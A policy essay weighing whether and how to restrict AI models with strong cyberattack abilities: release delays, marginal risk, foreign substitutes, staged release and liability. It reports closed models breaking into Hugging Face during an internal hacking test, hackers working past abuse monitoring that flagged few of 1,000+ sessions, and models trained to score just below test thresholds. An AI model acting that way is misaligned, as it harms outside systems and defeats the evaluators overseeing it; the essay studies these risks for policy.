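Whether delaying a model's release reduces harm depends on when defenders will fix the flaws it can find. If they will finish by the end of 2027 no matter when the model comes out, holding it back from January to July removes six months of danger. But if they start only when attackers have the model, and need a year from that point, the same delay postpones the year of danger without shortening it.

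Delaying a model's public release gains little if defenders can't use the model in the meantime, or if they find flaws but nobody installs the fixes. The think tank CEPA argues that restrictions will at best delay determined hackers and at worst leave defenders at a disadvantage. Staged release is meant to delay attackers, so the first point is hardly an objection to it. The harm to defenders is a good objection to a restriction that also shuts them out, as the US export order of June 2026 did for up to 18 days.

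### Small chances of very large losses

The benefits of a model arrive steadily, while much of the expected damage may come from one rare event. If a release raises the yearly chance of a $100 billion attack from 1% to 3%, it adds $2 billion to the expected annual loss. In most years no such attack would happen, so the release would look like a clear success.

This reasoning can support almost any restriction if its advocates can choose the probability. Nobody can measurably distinguish a 1% chance from a 3% chance of an event that has never happened, and in the GovAI survey even probabilities near 0.1% added billions to the expected loss.

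Restrictions can also make some rare disasters more likely. *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) describes a scenario in which 80% of AI use in liberal democracies runs on models under China's indirect control, and these models execute commands on everyone's servers. A hidden flaw in such a model could affect many organisations at once. Anyone who counts the unlikely catastrophes that restrictions might prevent also has to count those they might cause, and there are no good estimates for either.

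### How much monitoring catches

Amodei argues that open-weight models can carry more risk than closed ones because developers can hardly monitor them or apply safeguards to them. Saxe opposes restriction but partly agrees, since he thinks attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, which dedicated teams monitor for abuse.

A case from June 2026 suggests that those teams can miss a lot. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, Opus 4.5 flagged nine violations of its usage policy and GPT-5.2 flagged one. Researchers learned the details from the hacker's working files, which they obtained from a server he had broken into.

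Uren, who writes a newsletter on cyber policy, argues that safeguards can distinguish criminal hacking from authorised testing only if the developer knows who is asking and why. That favours closed models whose developers check their customers. It is a weaker argument for closed models that anyone can buy, though their developers can still close an account once somebody reports an attack. Anthropic closed accounts after it discovered the espionage campaign of 2025.

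### Marginal risk

An open-weight model adds little danger if attackers can already do the same harm just as easily without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) bases its analysis on this idea. It defines marginal risk as the additional risk that open models bring compared with closed models, older technology such as web search, or another relevant baseline. The paper applies its six-step framework to the automated search for software flaws. The table compares its answers with the position in late 2026.

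| Step | Answer in early 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | hackers, small groups and states search for flaws automatically | AI agents can also exploit the flaws |
| Risk without open models | attackers already had automated tools, some of them free | closed models on general sale, and resold access to them, add to this |
| Defences without open models | layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, the same search tools | also early access to closed models for vetted defenders |
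| Evidence of extra risk | no known case of successful criminal use | the FBI found that attackers using ARTEX mostly ran Chinese models |
| Ease of defending against new risk | AI would also strengthen defence | record numbers of fixes, but slow installation |
| Assumptions | defenders keep better tools and invest in them, and the balance does not shift dramatically | defenders' lead is a matter of months, investment is uneven, and the balance is in dispute |

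In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low, though they expected it to change as models improved. Their judgment covered only the search for flaws, and they wrote that the creation of malware needed a separate analysis. The judgment no longer holds as it stands, because its assumptions have weakened and the evidence of criminal use has changed.

No one has published enough evidence to support the opposite conclusion, that the marginal risk is now high. The FBI's finding shows which models attackers chose, but ARTEX also works with closed models, so some of the same attacks might have happened without open-weight models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also says it is unclear how much risk open-weight models will add compared with closed ones.

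How much risk a release adds depends on the baseline it is compared with. Thinking Machines published its Inkling models after concluding that they were unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. That is a reasonable test for one release, and the company says the finding was "important but not sufficient". But if every developer compares its model only with the latest open one, total risk can grow substantially even though each release adds little. Ten releases that each raise risk by 7% would together almost double it. Comparing each model with those available on a fixed date would avoid this problem, but it would attribute to one developer harm that earlier releases had already made possible.

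Marginal risk is a measure that can support either side. Restricting a particular model is useless if its marginal risk is low, but a high marginal risk doesn't settle whether the restriction would do more good than harm. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't settle release decisions, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks or account for what people lose when a developer holds a model back.

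### Substitutes from abroad

If one country restricts its developers, attackers can download a model from another. The US telecommunications agency NTIA warned that the risks would persist regardless of American policy if other countries able to build such models did not restrict them too. This objection is stronger now because the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so a rule that bound only American developers would not cover the models most worth restricting. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that companies across the American economy already use Chinese models, and that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market demands.

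Attackers can also buy resold access to closed models, or find ways to get better results from weaker ones. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that restricting one model doesn't stop an ability from spreading, and cites a case in which several agents working together replicated what a restricted frontier model could do.

The best answer to this objection is that an attacker needs more than a model's weights. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, which defends open models, points out that an attack also requires software that gives the model effective tools, and computing power to run it. Tech Policy Press adds that people usually download weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run models on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these companies. On this view, banning models that fail safety tests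 would make them as unattractive to ordinary users as other goods on criminal markets.

The people the ban is meant to stop are willing to use criminal markets to get around it. The ban would probably hinder amateurs and raise costs for gangs, but a state with its own data centres could ignore it, while honest users would be affected immediately.

The supply of foreign models may not last, either. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in July that Washington seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on a trade blacklist, and that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on AI technology, including open-weight models. If both governments restricted releases, attackers would have fewer substitutes for American models. Saxe thinks cooperation between the two countries is hopeless, given their record on Taiwan, Iran and climate change.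 Amodei thinks limited cooperation may be possible because China would benefit too, though his example is biological weapons. For now, capable attackers can switch to foreign models, so a restriction by the United States alone would be almost useless against them. This objection would not apply if China adopted the same restriction.

### Saxe's case for releasing more

Saxe argued in July 2026 that restriction fails and that closed models with strong cyber abilities should be widely available, under close monitoring. Like others, he expects defenders to win because of their numbers and computing power. He adds that defenders have more to gain from AI than attackers do, because a skilled and well-funded team could already break into any organisation without it.

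He also wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models. He accepts that this would give attackers more capabilities that no developer can monitor, but thinks the danger of running society's computers on Chinese models "dramatically outweighs" that risk. The House committee shares part of this concern, and its first recommendation is to build an American alternative.

One of Saxe's supporting claims, that the crisis implied by restrictionists had not arrived, is weaker now because AI-assisted attacks began to rise two months after he wrote it. But those attacks mostly used familiar weaknesses, which supports his view that organisations should first deal with unpatched software, exposed login pages and accounts with too many privileges.

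His argument for open weights has a larger gap, because he doesn't estimate either of the risks he compares. It also supports less than he asks for. To avoid dependence on Chinese models, American companies would need to publish open-weight models about as good as the Chinese ones, which would add little to what attackers can already download. They wouldn't need to publish a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, which no open-weight model had matched by December 2026.

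If Saxe is right about defenders' advantages, restricting public models is wrong as well as futile. But the advantages he relies on help large software companies far more than a hospital with old equipment.

### Uren's claim that the debate is moot

Uren reached a similar conclusion from the progress of open-weight models. He argued in June that ordinary hacking no longer needs a frontier model, and that the hacker who attacked 14 companies could now get the same help from a model running locally. He called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and said governments should therefore prepare for a world in which everyone has a model at the level of Mythos 5 on their own computer.

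His evidence at the time was weaker than this. In the main evaluation he cited, a Kimi model was competitive on structured tasks but worse than closed models at finding and exploiting flaws. Later results gave his forecast more support. Kimi K3.1 Pro, published in November, matched Mythos 5 on simulated networks, though it won't run on an ordinary desktop computer.

The debate over Mythos became largely moot about seven months after Anthropic announced the first version. Restrictions aimed at that level of ability are therefore late now, but earlier ones may still have been useful, because defenders had those months to find and fix flaws. What to do about the next level of ability remains an open question. A restriction that delays wide access by only half a year can be worthwhile if it does little harm and defenders use the time.

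### Who pays for a restriction

A ban on using open-weight models would mainly restrict people who obey the law. Amodei makes this point against the proposed American ban on Chinese models, arguing that bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. The argument seems decisive for cyber risk, because stopping a bank from running DeepSeek may protect the bank from flaws in the model but would not stop a criminal from running it.

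Open models can save small companies a lot of money. Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* mentions a start-up founder who cut his monthly AI bill from $800 to nothing, and an AI assistant company, Lindy, that replaced Claude Sonnet with a DeepSeek model. Restrictions would also hurt researchers. In Axios's *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, says losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", since scientists can study and modify open-weight models more freely than closed ones. Tse and colleagues add that restrictions would hurt people whose languages closed developers neglect, and places without reliable internet.

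Defenders use public models too. CEPA gives the example of Hugging Face, which ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to investigate an attack. An investigator may not want to send stolen files and passwords to an outside company, and a closed model may refuse to examine malicious code.

These losses depend heavily on the kind of restriction. A ban on existing models would take away tools that people already use. If a developer instead delayed a new model by six months, the founder and the researchers could keep using the old ones and would lose only the improvement. The losses are therefore a strong argument against a broad ban, but a much weaker one against a short delay for a few very capable models.

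### Concentrated control

If only a few companies are allowed to offer the most capable models, their customers depend on those companies' decisions. The 32 signatories warn that this would create single points of failure and leave critical technology in a few hands. The export order of June 2026 supports their warning, because that single government decision led Anthropic to switch off two models for all its customers.

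A developer can also change what customers get without telling them. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* describes how Anthropic at first sent some Claude Fable 5 requests to a weaker model without notice, when a user seemed to be copying Fable's abilities to train another model. Anthropic apologised after researchers objected, and made the switches visible two days after the launch.

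Closed models are not always contained, either. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points to an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's closed models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability.

Defenders of open weights usually point to diversity. Kapoor and colleagues argue that people can customise open models, so applications built on them may be less likely to fail together. But Tse and colleagues warn that customised copies of one model may keep the same flaws. They also note that an open-weight developer can't force users to install a fix, whereas the provider of a closed model can correct it for everyone at once.

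A choice of several independent models, some of which can be open, protects against shared failure. This is an argument against a permanent ban, which would limit the choice to a handful of suppliers. It is a weak argument against delaying one model by a few months.

### Who gains from each answer

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group, made the latest appeal to preserve access to open-weight models. Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2 December 2026) reported that the group saw benefits from these models across industry sectors, including lower AI costs. BSA's *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026) had argued in August that restrictions on use would raise costs, reduce competition and deprive defenders of models that they can inspect and run themselves.

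BSA's members build products with both open and closed models, so cheap open models reduce their costs and give them more bargaining power over suppliers. MLex's *Business Software Alliance calls for US AI law 'preemption with precision'* names OpenAI and Microsoft among the members. These interests don't make BSA's reasoning wrong, but its members would receive many of the benefits it describes, while a cyberattack might harm people who have no connection to them.

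Closed developers have the opposite interest. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning Washington about powerful open-weight models. It also reported that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, saw a risk of regulatory capture, meaning safety rules that protect large companies from competitors. Two days after the report, OpenAI signed the industry statement supporting open weights. OpenAI's positions are compatible, since it told Axios that it favoured open models within a national framework, but it had not explained how the framework would work.

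Amodei agrees that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but says he doesn't want one. Mandatory testing could also favour Anthropic, which already has the staff to do it, though he would exempt less capable models built by start-ups and universities. Mishcon de Reya objects that Anthropic's warnings about China concern who holds the capability, which is more a matter of national policy than of safety.

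In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) complains that self-interest on all sides has kept the discussion shallow. One way around this is to give more weight to what people say against their own interest. For example, Z.ai's staff accept that open release calls for more caution, the industry signatories admit that modified models are hard to trace, and Anthropic's chief executive opposes banning his competitors' products.

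### A break-even example

A simple calculation shows which assumptions matter most. All the numbers in it are illustrative. The harm that a delay averts is

extra expected damage per year × years of delay × share of that harm averted

Suppose an unrestricted model would add $5 billion a year to expected damage, a figure within the range from the GovAI survey. If a six-month delay averted 30% of the damage expected in that period, it would save $5 billion × 0.5 × 0.3, or $0.75 billion. The delay is worthwhile if people lose less than that by waiting for the model.

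| Assumption | Extra damage per year | Share averted | Saved by a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $5 billion | 30% | $0.75 billion |
| Half of the attackers it would stop use a foreign model instead | $5 billion | 15% | $0.375 billion |
| Nine in ten of them do so | $5 billion | 3% | $0.075 billion |
| Starting case, plus a 5% yearly chance of a $100 billion attack | $10 billion | 30% | $1.5 billion |
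| The same tail risk, with nine in ten using a foreign model | $10 billion | 3% | $0.15 billion |

Foreign substitutes push the saving towards zero, and even a substantial risk of a $100 billion attack doesn't offset that reduction. The fourth row may also overstate the saving, because it relies on the assumption that a delay would avert the same share of catastrophic attacks as of ordinary ones. A state with its own capable model might be behind the catastrophic attack.

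The benefits lost are just as uncertain. If each user lost as much as the founder who saved $800 a month, each would lose $4,800 over six months, and the losses of about 156,000 users would cancel out the $0.75 billion. A ban on existing models could easily affect that many people. A delay to a new model would cost each of them much less, because they could keep using the old one.

The calculation depends on two further assumptions that favour restriction. The first is that the $5 billion is all damage beyond what attackers could cause without this model, an amount that shrinks each time someone publishes a comparable one. The second is that the delay prevents the harm that would have occurred during it, when some of that harm may only be postponed.

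### Rules tied to a specific ability

Most of these objections are strongest against a broad ban, so many proposals are narrower. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) proposes evaluating and controlling specific high-risk capabilities instead of whole models. For example, a rule might apply only to models that let moderately skilled people write elite exploits. The great majority of open-weight models would be unaffected.

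NTIA agrees that targeted restrictions may have fewer downsides than broad ones, but warns that restrictions based on specific benchmarks can miss important risks. A developer could also train a model to score just below the threshold on the official test. Many AI companies have already committed to certain safeguards if a model crosses a threshold. Zhang notes that nobody knows whether companies would keep these commitments under pressure. A company whose rival is about to publish a similar model has a reason to reinterpret its commitments.

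### Testing before release

Amodei proposes testing whether open models are dangerous instead of assuming that they are dangerous or safe. The tests could apply to every capable model regardless of origin, although he acknowledges that testing would have to be global to be effective.

Tests of open-weight models need to cover what users might modify the model to do. Before releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines trained versions of it to comply with harmful requests and measured their capabilities. It also gave four outside organisations early access, and one of them tested for dangerous cyber abilities. This is a sensible standard, because users can remove the safeguard that a test of the model's refusals would measure.

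Someone also has to decide which test results are bad enough to stop a release. In July 2026 Axios found that the United States had no detailed safety standards for its own models. Without such standards, a test can inform defenders, as the British and American assessment of Kimi K3 did, but developers can't use it to determine whether to release a model.

### Staged release

*Beyond the Binary* proposes several tiers of access, with a model becoming more open only as its developer shows that this is safe. Thinking Machines describes possible stages, in which selected defenders first use the model through the company's service and the public then gets monitored access. The company might later release the weights, which vetted safety researchers could examine in the meantime.

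Customers could also adapt the model on the developer's machines without receiving the weights. This keeps many of the benefits of openness, and the developer can still cut off anyone who misuses the model. Thinking Machines sells such a service, so it would profit from this stage. The service would not help a hospital that can't send patient data outside its own network.

Staged release fits the strongest arguments for restriction, because it keeps the release decision reversible for longer and lets defenders use the model before the public can. Its weakness is that rivals may not wait. Thinking Machines admits that the stages have to move quickly to remain relevant, and it has not yet said what evidence should allow a model to advance.

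### Filtering the training data

Users can't easily make a model reveal what it never learned. Thinking Machines hopes developers can remove dangerous knowledge from training data without making a model less useful. It finds this most plausible in biology, where much of the danger comes from specific laboratory results that a model learns from particular documents.

Hacking is a harder case for filtering because it draws on general programming skill, as Moonshot's modest results with Kimi K3.1 Pro suggest. Filtering is still a much smaller restriction than withholding a model, and users who don't do security work lose nothing. But defenders also lose some ability, and they can't get it back by proving who they are.

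### Liability

Governments could let developers publish any model but hold them liable for the harm it causes. Developers would then have a reason to test carefully, and insurers might charge more to cover risky releases.

Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, argue that licensing and liability for downstream harm would both hurt open developers more than closed ones. A closed developer can limit its liability by blocking misuse, but an open developer would remain liable for copies it can't see. Fewer companies would then be likely to publish weights at all, so liability would in effect act as a ban. Bommasani and colleagues think some rules would work better if they applied closer to where people use the models.

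BSA takes a similar view and wants governments to "Tie responsibility to conduct, not release". This would give companies that deploy AI agents carelessly a reason to take more care. It would do little to deter criminals, who already break the law and rarely get caught.

Liability also works badly for the largest losses. A company that causes $10 billion of damage may not have $10 billion, and victims would struggle to collect from a developer in another country. A narrower rule could hold developers liable only if they skipped agreed tests or ignored a dangerous result. Open developers could then limit their liability by testing before release, but governments have yet to write the standards this rule would depend on.
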